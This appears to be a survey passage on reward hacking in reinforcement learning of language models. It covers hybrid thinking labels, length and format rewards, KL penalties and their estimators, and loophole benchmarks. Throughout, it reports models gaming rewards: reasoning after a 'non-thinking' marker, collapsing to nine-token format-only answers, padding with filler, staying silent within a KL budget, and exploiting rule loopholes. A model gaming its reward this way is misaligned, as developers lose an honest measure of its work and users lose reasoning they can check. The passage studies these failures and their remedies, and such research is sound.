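Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens even when a question is easy. To avoid this, some developers train hybrid models, which choose for each question between thinking mode and a direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods from 2025, AutoThink and AdaptThink. In both, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the reasoning section. If the model's first token is the marker that closes the section, the section is empty and the trainer labels the response non-thinking. Otherwise, the trainer labels it thinking. A correct answer receives a higher reward if it is labeled non-thinking.

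Because the label depends on one token, a model can write the closing marker first and then reason at length. In one AutoThink response, the model closes the empty section, works through the problem with remarks such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes the closing marker again and gives the correct answer. The trainer labels the whole response non-thinking and gives it the higher reward.

In thinking mode, AutoThink's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the non-thinking label, it is 2 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a model answers correctly with probability p in both modes, its expected reward is p in thinking mode and 3p − 1 with the non-thinking label. A model that reasons after the closing marker loses no accuracy, so switching to the non-thinking label raises its expected reward on any question it solves more than half the time. At 80%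 accuracy, for example, the expected reward rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

Gan and colleagues tested the model from the first stage of AutoThink's training, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on five maths benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share labelled non-thinking | Average tokens, non-thinking | Average tokens, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.8% | 10,845 | 11,976 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.4% | 8,858 | 12,223 |
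| Olympiad | 37.3% | 3,806 | 10,033 |
| AMC 2023 | 58.1% | 3,980 | 10,114 |
| Minerva | 16.8% | 1,893 | 4,212 |

On AIME 2024, the non-thinking responses were only 9% shorter than the thinking ones, so most of the reasoning was still there under a different label. The label did carry some information, since the gap is much wider on the last three benchmarks. But the table probably overstates the label's effect, because a model that picks non-thinking for easier questions would write less on those questions in either mode.

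In this case the model kept its reasoning, and the developers did not get the saving they had trained for. The model also lost little task reward, with its accuracy on AIME 2024 falling from 28.6% before the hybrid training to 27.1% after it.

AdaptThink limits the length of non-thinking responses, but uses the same limit for every question. Gan and colleagues argue that no single limit works, because a model can reason at length about 1 + 1 in fewer tokens than a plain solution to an AIME problem needs. A limit low enough to catch that reasoning would also rule out the plain AIME solution. With its default setting, AdaptThink's non-thinking responses averaged 4,076 tokens on AIME 2024, far fewer than AutoThink's but still long for a direct answer.

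### A limit for each question

Gan and colleagues' own method, TNT, bases the length limit for non-thinking responses on the model's thinking responses to the same question. A thinking response contains reasoning followed by a written solution, which normally includes only the steps that lead to the answer. TNT sets the limit at twice the average length of these solutions, so if they average 450 tokens, a non-thinking response may use 900. If none of the responses to a question use thinking mode, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A non-thinking response over the limit receives a reward of −2, whether or not it is correct. The other rewards are the same as AutoThink's.

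GRPO gives the policy little incentive to loosen the limit by writing longer solutions in thinking mode. The response with the longer solution gets no extra reward, and a higher limit can only raise the rewards of other responses in the group, which lowers that response's advantage.

Gan and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the limit, and measured the share of non-thinking responses that contained words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Without the limit, the share rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. With the limit, it was 0%, 7.2% and 5.1% at the same steps. Because only the reward differed between the two runs, this is some of the best evidence in the literature that a flawed reward term causes models to satisfy it without behaving as intended.

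The finished TNT model stayed below 10% on all five benchmarks. Counting words like "Wait" is a weak measure on its own, since a model can reason without writing them, but the response lengths are consistent with this result. TNT's non-thinking responses averaged 995 tokens on AIME 2024 and 837 over the five benchmarks.

Over all responses, average length fell 54%, from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. For two other starting models, length fell 41% and 52%, and accuracy rose slightly in both. At least half of the original model's reasoning was therefore unnecessary after this training.

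On the hardest questions, however, little of the reduction in tokens came from direct answers. On AIME 2024, TNT used the non-thinking label for 1.7% of its responses. Its thinking responses averaged 8,633 tokens, about half the original model's average, although the reward has no term for their length. The 16,000-token limit on responses during training may be one cause, since a response that is cut off before its answer gets no reward.

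Thinkless, another hybrid method from 2025, had an even lower rate of reasoning words than TNT. It first trains the model on about two million written examples of both modes, 50 times the number of problems used for reinforcement learning. The examples establish what a non-thinking response looks like before any reward applies. But the resulting model almost never answered directly, with no non-thinking responses on either AIME benchmark and at most 5% on the others.

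The reduction in response length also depends on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, TNT used 8,803 tokens per response, compared with 17,343 for the original model, and scored one point lower. AdaptThink with its default setting had shortened responses on maths but not on these questions, where it used 17,627 tokens.

### What shorter reasoning costs

A model can lower its token count by putting its reasoning where it isn't counted, by removing padding, or by leaving out necessary steps. Accuracy helps distinguish the last two. Gan and colleagues tested several public models that other researchers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. These included Efficient-Reasoning, which was trained with a length penalty, and ThinkPrune, whose training gave no reward to any response over a cutoff.

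| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Minerva accuracy | Minerva tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.0% | 12,736 | 26.2% | 7,490 |
| Efficient-Reasoning, penalty weight zero | 38.2% | 9,456 | 28.3% | 4,666 |
| Efficient-Reasoning, heaviest penalty tested | 33.2% | 6,039 | 19.7% | 1,444 |
| ThinkPrune, 4,000-token cutoff | 36.7% | 6,039 | 28.3% | 3,353 |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 28.7% | 3,150 |

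Reinforcement learning with no length penalty already cut a quarter of the tokens and slightly improved accuracy, so part of the original reasoning was padding. The heaviest penalty then lowered accuracy by five points. ThinkPrune reached the same average length but lost much less accuracy, because it distributed the cuts differently across benchmarks. The penalty shortened responses by 81% on Minerva and 44% on AIME 2024, while ThinkPrune shortened them by 55% and 52%. Under the penalty, accuracy hardly changed on AIME 2024 but fell by 6.5 points on Minerva, so some of the text the model cut there had evidently been useful.

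The two groups of researchers also trained their models differently, so the form of the length term may not explain the whole difference. In both cases, though, the responses got shorter. The heavy penalty had the effect its developers wanted but reduced task reward too much, which is a tuning problem and not a case of a model satisfying the penalty without the intended behavior.

Accuracy is a poor guide when a model can guess the answer, as it can on multiple-choice questions. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model on such questions. Their first length term penalised only overlong responses, and the two thresholds they tried for it led to nearly the same length. In the run they describe in detail, the average response fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 and then recovered to 465.

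Adly and colleagues considered 465 tokens reasonable for a multiple-choice question. But some of the responses were badly written and contained apparent hallucinations, so the researchers concluded from reading them that the penalty had begun to suppress reasoning the model needed. The benchmark scores they published are for a model trained with a different length term. They also warn that a model can choose the right answer through nonsensical reasoning, so even good scores would not have shown whether the lost text was useful.

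Answers can also become short without any length penalty. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Its responses became steadily shorter, and often incomplete, while its accuracy reward rose. Researchers who only compare a model before and after training could easily attribute a change like this to a length penalty.

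Their remedy penalises a wrong response if it is shorter than the shortest correct response in its group. If the shortest correct response has 120 tokens, a wrong one with 80 is 40 tokens short, and the penalty grows with that gap up to a maximum. Correct responses are not penalised for being short. This stabilised the average length, but adding 40 tokens of filler to the wrong response avoids the penalty as well as adding useful work does. The penalty also can't apply when the whole group is wrong, because there is no correct response to compare against, and this is when a model is most likely to stop working on the problem early.

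### Rewards for longer output

After trying the overlong penalty, Adly and colleagues tested a reward that decreases with length for correct answers and increases with length for wrong ones. The increase is meant to encourage the model to keep exploring when it has not found the solution.

The model can collect this reward on a question it will get wrong anyway by writing anything at all, and it began to repeat phrases. Kimi k1.5's length reward had the opposite problem, since a model that was likely to fail could gain by stopping at once. Adly and colleagues do not report how often the model repeated phrases or how much reward it gained by doing so.

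Adly and colleagues responded with another auxiliary term, a penalty that applies when too few of a response's three-word sequences are unique. A model can satisfy it by writing filler that doesn't repeat itself. Around step 526 of the final run, the model added meaningless phrases and put asterisks around nearly every word. But its repetition score got worse at the same time, so it was not satisfying the term with non-repeating filler. The model later recovered, and the researchers treat the episode as instability.

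Another way to encourage reasoning is to compare its length with that of the answer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on maths and science questions and on open-ended requests, such as writing tasks. A reward model scored the open-ended answers. Without a length penalty, those answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to reward models' tendency to score long answers higher, which makes it a case of gaming the task reward.

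Their main penalty depends on D, the length of the answer minus the length of the reasoning, in tokens:

$$
\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}0 & D\le 512\\[2pt] \dfrac{512-D}{1536} & 512<D\le 2048\\[6pt] -1 & D>2048\end{cases}
$$

The penalty is multiplied by 2 and added to a score that runs from −5 to 5. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, D is 900 and the weighted penalty is about −0.5. The model can remove the penalty by cutting 388 tokens from the answer or by adding 388 tokens to the reasoning, even if the added tokens don't help with the answer. A second penalty discourages answers longer than 1,024 tokens, but it stops increasing at 4,096.

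With the penalties in place, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning and answers grew longer together, but the answers were shorter than before the penalties were added. The comparison covers only length, so we can't tell from it whether the reasoning was deliberation or filler.

Another run suggests that filler is a real risk. When Zeng and colleagues kept the penalties but trained only on open-ended requests, both parts of the response began to grow sharply after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around step 150. They thought the model was padding its text without substantive reasoning. Longer reasoning keeps D small, so this penalty does little to prevent the growth. Adding the maths and science questions made the growth gradual. On those questions, extra reasoning increases the reward only if it leads to the right answer, and habits learned there may carry over to open-ended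 requests.

### A format reward met in nine tokens

A model that writes a stock sentence between reasoning tags, as in the earlier example, could earn its full format reward with no real reasoning there. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report an even simpler case in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They gave Qwen3-8B a research goal and two ideas, and trained it to predict which idea had done better on a published benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model also earned half a point for using the reasoning tags and another half for labelling its answer, and lost half a point for each omission. It was supposed to explain its prediction between the tags.

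Late in a run of about 24,000 steps, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped. Then the length collapsed to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to its earlier level. These responses contained the parts that the format and answer checks required, but no reasoning.

Mule and colleagues' reward contains no length penalty, so the model gained nothing directly from being brief. The preceding jump in length may explain the short responses. Training cut responses off at 3,600 tokens, and a response cut off before its answer loses points for both correctness and format. A nine-token response is never cut off, so once the policy began producing a few of these, they would have scored well above the rest of their groups.

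This case closely fits the definition of cheap satisfaction. The measured format was perfect and the reward had recovered, but the reasoning that the format stood for had disappeared. Comparing the models that Mule and colleagues trained in different ways can help show whether the lost reasoning had improved the predictions. They count a prediction as correct only if the model picks the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%.

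| Training | Reasoning before the prediction | Main test | Other fields | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on labels only | None | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from the start | Disappeared during training | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | Coherent | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | Brief and superficial | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

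The model with coherent reasoning did worse than the label-only model on two tests and better on one. The model with superficial reasoning scored best on both outside tests, although it gave reasons such as one idea being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Such reasoning therefore seems to have contributed little to accuracy.

Coherent reasoning may still have been valuable to the people using the predictions. On the most closely matched pairs, the model that lost its reasoning was right 79.1% of the time when the better idea had the longer description and 59.2% of the time when it had the shorter one. A user who sees only nine tokens cannot check whether length influenced a particular prediction. The model that reasoned coherently was also biased, scoring 71.3% and 57.1% on the same two groups, but its users at least had an argument to examine.

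Mule and colleagues first tried a stricter check, penalising responses of fewer than 600 characters and raising the weight of the KL penalty tenfold. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction. Checking the markers more carefully has the same weakness. A parser that allows only one closing marker would have rejected the AutoThink response that contained two, but the model could do the same reasoning and leave out the second marker.

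Starting from a model that already reasoned worked better. Mule and colleagues took explanations from published papers for 170 of their training pairs and trained the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning. The reasoning then stayed coherent with DAPO, but with Dr. GRPO it shrank over training to the superficial reasons described above. Thinkless relies on the same principle, with far more examples.

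### Multiplying the terms

When a trainer adds rewards together, a policy can make up for a low score on one with a high score on another. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, multiply them instead. Their model answers questions about images, and first states whether the question needs reasoning. A judging reward J is 1 if this decision matches a label for the question's difficulty. A second model rates the reasoning for logic, factual support and consistency with the answer, and the average of its three ratings is T. The answer reward A is 1 if the answer is correct. With a format reward F, the total is

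$$
R=0.9\,(J\times T\times A)+0.1\,F
$$

Suppose the model wrongly calls a hard question easy, produces worthless reasoning, and guesses the correct answer. An average of J, T and A would give it a third of the maximum reward, while the product gives it zero.

In Shu and colleagues' comparison, multiplying beat averaging on all three benchmarks, by 3.3 points on MathVision, 3.1 on LogicVista and 2.3 on MMMU. They attribute the difference to reward hacking under averaging, but they report only benchmark scores, not how often the hacking happened. The format reward is still added separately, so a well-formed response with worthless content earns 0.1.

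Multiplying the terms keeps the policy from neglecting one for another, but it doesn't make any of them a better measure. Li and colleagues multiplied their diversity score by the reward for a correct answer, and their policy still raised the score with text in other languages. Satisfying a term earns nothing unless the answer is also correct, so a product steers the policy away from cruder failures and towards easy ways to satisfy the term while still answering correctly. In SAIL-RL, the protection against empty reasoning comes mainly from the model that rates it, and a policy might learn to write what that model rates highly.

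A length penalty can also multiply the task reward. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Their accuracy metric ignored synonyms, so listing more words could only improve the chance of a match. The model gamed this task reward by producing long lists, and the length penalty was the remedy. They tested three versions of the penalty, which keep 25%, 50% or 61% of the accuracy reward when the true list has three emotions and the model names six.

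All three versions stopped the long lists and lowered the score from 68.4 by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The metric gave higher scores to long lists, so this small drop may not mean the output got worse. The strictest version also made the reward deteriorate during training, and Lian and colleagues preferred the two milder ones. When they removed the reasoning section, the score went up. They suggest that the reasoning examples the model had learned from were too noisy to help.

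Reasoning was more useful in SAIL-RL. Adding the thinking reward T to a reward for correct answers raised scores on four reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points. T also kept the reasoning almost perfectly consistent with the final answers, while consistency fell late in training with the answer reward alone. However, consistency is one of the three ratings that make up T, so it is not an independent check.

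The judging reward, like AutoThink's, rewards the model's decision about whether to think, and token counts help show whether the model actually skips reasoning when it chooses to answer directly. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the model chose to think on 7.5% of questions and used 1.2 times as many tokens as when it never thought. Thinking on every question took 4.7 times as many. If its direct answers were as short as when it never thought, thinking on 7.5% of questions would take about 1.3 times as many tokens, so the model does not seem to have hidden reasoning in them. There was also little incentive to do so, since thinking on every question lowered accuracy on OCRBench from 90.5% to 88.7%. On MathVision, where thinking raised accuracy from 27.6% to 48.7%, the model chose to think on 99.8% of questions.

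## Experiments on KL penalties

Researchers testing a KL penalty need to tell whether the policy has kept the reference model's good behaviour or only a low KL divergence. The difference is easy to see in the language-model experiment that accompanies Cohen and colleagues' theorems on imitative reference models.

### A KL budget spent on silence

In the experiment, an agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, writes the student's lines and also serves as the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier rates how positive it sounds from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The conversation ends at 256 tokens. A kind or helpful teacher would earn a good reward, but few people would want a teacher who put getting cheerful replies above everything else.

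Cohen and colleagues first tried a KL penalty with a fixed weight per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A weight large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to produce that much divergence.

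They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student then replies with an empty message too, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. This raises the agent's total reward because rewards are summed over all replies, and more replies fit when each exchange is short. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 1 point, five fit into 256 tokens, for a total of 5. If an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, 32 fit, for a total of 16.

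Silence uses little of the KL budget after the first few turns, because Mixtral tends to continue whatever pattern is in the transcript. An empty line from the teacher is improbable at first, so producing one uses a lot of the budget. After several empty turns, Mixtral gives another empty turn a high probability, and the agent can stay silent with almost no additional KL. The 20-nat agents also used some of their budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they still used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

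GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the 10-nat agents better than plain Mixtral in 15.3% of pairs and the 20-nat agents better in 11.3%, with margins of error of about four points. In direct comparisons between the two kinds of agent, it preferred the 20-nat ones only 17.7% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but it is easy to notice when a teacher has stopped talking.

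This comes close to the definition of cheap satisfaction. The agents raised their reward and stayed within their budget, but lost the ordinary conversation that the budget was supposed to protect. They also gamed the task reward, which was not meant to reward empty replies.

A KL limit tighter than 10 or 20 nats might have prevented the silence, but it would also have ruled out useful changes of the same size, so this may not be just a tuning problem. Ten nats is enough for a policy to do every time what Mixtral would do in one conversation out of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

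### Total divergence and divergence per token

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens, kept the total budgets the same, and trained the agents further. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of their turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. This happened even though the change halved the average divergence per token, which might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral.

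This happens because most of the KL divergence comes from the switch to silence. Suppose the switch adds 8 nats and staying silent adds none. The average KL divergence per token is then 0.031 nats over 256 tokens, 0.016 over 512 and 0.0008 over 10,000, although the agent behaves the same way in all three cases. The agent is also silent for the largest share of the longest conversation.

Two of the settings, a budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512, have the same average of 0.039 nats per token, but the agents with 20 nats were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL. Their advice matters more for reasoning models, whose long responses can have a large total even when the average is very low. But even the total doesn't show whether the changes were harmful.

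The experiment doesn't test an important step of the theoretical argument. The argument depends on policies with nearly maximal reward being simple, because a good imitator gives simple behaviour more probability. Silence happens to be both simple and probably optimal here. With a different reward, the best strategy might be complicated, and the imitator might give it far less probability. The experiment does support the claim that a policy can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour at a small KL divergence, even if the people being imitated would hardly ever behave that way.

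### Where the penalty helps

The KL penalty does protect against some failures. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared it with no penalty and with the paper's own method on three kinds of task reward.

Their method rests on the idea that faulty rewards often have sharp peaks. A correct answer stays correct if the model rewords it slightly, whereas an answer that earns its score through odd formatting may lose it when the formatting changes. To steer training away from sharp peaks, they maximise

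$$
J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2
$$

where J is the average reward and γ sets the strength of the second term. The gradient ∇J is the direction in parameter space that raises the reward fastest, and its length is large where the reward changes steeply. The trainer estimates the extra term by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and computing the gradient again. In one of their set-ups this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

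All the models in the table belong to the Qwen2.5 family. AlpacaFarm is a set of general requests, and its figures are the share of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to a reference answer. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and its figures are true accuracy, even where another language model supplied the reward.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
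|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
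| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped whenever a learned model supplied the reward. The clearest case is the last row, where the policy ended at 1.9% accuracy without the penalty and 55.5% with it. In the judge experiments, Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy raise its score by adding needless brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

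With rule-based rewards, the penalty made no real difference for the larger model and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points. A small enough weight would have given the same results as no penalty, so the drop partly reflects the choice of weight.

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. But it is also an auxiliary term, and a policy might satisfy it without avoiding faulty rewards. Shen's bound implies that the gradient shrinks along with the policy's entropy, so a policy could reduce this term by giving nearly the same answer every time. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. The test results suggest that neither problem did much harm here. Their theory provides weaker support than these results, since it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that varies smoothly, and neither assumption fits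 language models well.

In the same experiments, the smaller policy earned one reward on GSM8K for correct answers and another for correct format. Without regularisation, it followed the format slightly more closely but got fewer answers right than with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking. It isn't cheap satisfaction as defined here, because the answers actually had the required format and the policy lost task reward.

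They make a similar claim about the MATH benchmark. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rule-based rewards and sorted the questions into five groups by initial accuracy. Without regularisation, accuracy rose only on the easiest group, from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at step 1,000. It fell on the other four, including from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest and from 76.2% to 73.9% on the second easiest. They interpret this as the policy concentrating on easy questions, but because accuracy fell even on the second-easiest group, it looks more like a general decline. With gradient regularisation, accuracy improved on all five groups.

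### Moving the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. The KL penalty then penalizes how far the policy has moved since the last reset rather than since the start of training.

The formula for the best policy shows how much freedom this adds. The first stage leads to a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The reset makes that policy the new reference, so the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again:

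$$
\pi_2\propto\pi_1\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{2r}{\beta}\right)
$$

If each stage uses the previous stage's policy as its reference, the best policy after i stages is the same as the best policy after a single stage with a KL weight of β/i. Suppose the reward is normally distributed with a variance of 1 under the original model, and β is 0.5. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference would see 2 nats at the end of every stage, but after five stages the divergence from the original model would be 50 nats.

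Whether this drift is harmful depends on the reward. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained a separate reward model on its preferences. The table shows how often the large model scored a policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
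|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference gave large gains for three of the four models. If the extra freedom fully explained these gains, a fixed reference with a smaller β should have done equally well, but with Pythia 1B, no tested β matched the resets. The formula describes where an ideal optimiser would end up, while the result of real training evidently also depends on the updates made along the way.

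Their explanation is that resets lead the policy into flatter regions. In a run of Pythia 1B, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly just after a reset. When the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank again, and so did the trained reward model's errors on the policy's summaries, so the next stage began with a more accurate reward. The run shows that these quantities moved together, but not which caused which.

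The advantage didn't carry over fully to AlpacaFarm. Resets scored half a point above the ordinary KL penalty with the smallest model, half a point below it with the middle one, and 3.6 points below it with the largest.

### Rule systems with loopholes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether regularisation stops a policy from exploiting gaps in written rules. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before an amendment closed known loopholes, and the other 40 contain invented rules with planted loopholes.

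The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan. A second language model turns the plan into actions and scores the simulated outcome. Nobody asks the policy to look for loopholes. When it finds one, the system adds a rule against it to the next prompt, so the policy has to find another loophole to improve its score.

The main measure is recall, the share of historical amendments for which the policy found at least one matching loophole. Reinforcement learning reached 61.3% recall across the 32 historical systems. Here the policy is gaming the task reward, but Liu and colleagues also varied two auxiliary terms on three of the systems.

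| Setting | Weights tested | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 0.70 |
| KL penalty | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |

Recall didn't fall steadily as either weight rose. The individual results come in steps of 0.1, so one more or one fewer loophole in one system changes the average by about 0.03. Nearly every difference in the table therefore amounts to a single loophole. These figures rule out a dramatic effect, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes the policy's output less varied, had the largest effect, reducing recall to 0.57.

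A KL penalty can at most hold the policy at its reference model, which already finds many of the loopholes. When Liu and colleagues sampled plans from the untrained model in a single pass, recall over the 32 systems was 53.8%. When they gave it the growing list of new rules without training it, recall was 42.8%. Even an unlimited penalty would leave much of the exploitation in place, because it discourages change whether or not the original behaviour was acceptable. Recall also doesn't show whether the trained policies kept their KL divergence low while exploiting the rules, so it can't test whether capable learners easily satisfy a KL penalty.

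In a separate experiment on all 32 historical systems, Liu and colleagues multiplied the points that the scoring scheme deducts for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first loophole but hardly changed recall. These deductions are part of the task reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about auxiliary terms.

The design helps explain why the deductions had so little effect. A plan that follows the rules as written may never incur a deduction. The trainer also converts scores into ranks within each group of plans before computing the reward, so making a deduction twenty times larger doesn't change the rank of a plan that the deduction already puts last. Larger deductions might have more effect in a set-up that used raw scores. Liu and colleagues ask readers to interpret the failed defences narrowly, as evidence about standard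 regularisation in their own set-up.

### Estimating the divergence

So far, the KL penalty has appeared as a known number. In practice, the trainer estimates the divergence from the responses that the policy happens to write. For each token, let u be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two common estimates:

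$$
K_1=-\ln u\qquad\qquad K_3=u-1-\ln u
$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. K3 adds u − 1, which averages to zero over samples from the policy, so both average to the KL divergence.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The true divergence is 0.51 nats. K1 is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, while K3 is 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B. Both average 0.51, but many developers prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample and is never negative.

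A correct average does not guarantee a correct update. When the policy's parameters change, the average estimate changes in two ways. The estimate for each given text changes, and so does the probability of writing that text. For an estimate K, the full gradient is

$$
\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[K]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta K+K\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]
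$$

The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts. The first comes from how the KL estimate for a given sample changes with the model's parameters, and the second from how the probability of drawing that sample changes. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the trainer treats it as a fixed score and uses only the second part. If the developer puts it in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself and uses only the first part, because it can't differentiate through sampling.

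For K1, the first part averages to zero. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the derivative. The remaining term makes each token the policy wrote slightly less likely, and over many samples these effects cancel out. A developer who puts K1 in the loss can therefore see an accurate estimate of the divergence while applying no average pressure to reduce it.

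The table shows the average push on A's probability in the two-token example, with the policy at 0.5 and at 0.1. A positive number means a push towards the reference model's 0.9. The last column gives the results from *A Comedy of Estimators*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems.

| Estimate and place | Push when A has probability 0.5 | Push when A has probability 0.1 | Training result |
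|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (exact gradient) | 2.2 | 4.4 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the reward | 0.6 | −4.5 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.6 | 8.9 | Stable |

With K3 in the reward, the penalty can drive the policy away from the reference model. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.1, much lower than the reference model does, u is 9 and K3 is 5.8. For B, K3 is only 1.3. The trainer therefore penalises A more heavily, and the policy uses it even less. In the language-model runs, this setup caused partial or complete collapse at all four weights tested, from 0.05 to 1.

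Training with K1 in the loss should resemble training with no penalty, since its effects on the model average to zero. At weights of 0.05 and 0.1, the Qwen model performed about as well as it did without a penalty. At 0.3 and 1, its training became unstable, probably because these effects still add noise. When the trainer made four updates from each batch of responses instead of one, the Qwen runs collapsed at every weight.

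GRPO normally puts K3, an estimator of the KL divergence, directly in the loss. This was stable, but the average gradient of K3 is that of the forward KL divergence at each token. The formula for the best policy therefore applies to the objective that developers write down, but a standard GRPO run follows a different gradient.

Putting K1 in the reward gave better models than putting K3 in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. The Llama model's scores were 15.9% higher on maths and 3.7% higher on the science tests. Putting either estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and this also beat K3 in the loss. Larger weights consistently lowered scores, so in these tests the benefit came from computing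 a light penalty correctly rather than from making it stronger.

Large training runs often use responses from a slightly older version of the policy to save time. None of the four configurations gives an exact gradient in that case. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept such runs stable, whereas training was unstable with no penalty or with either of the other two configurations.

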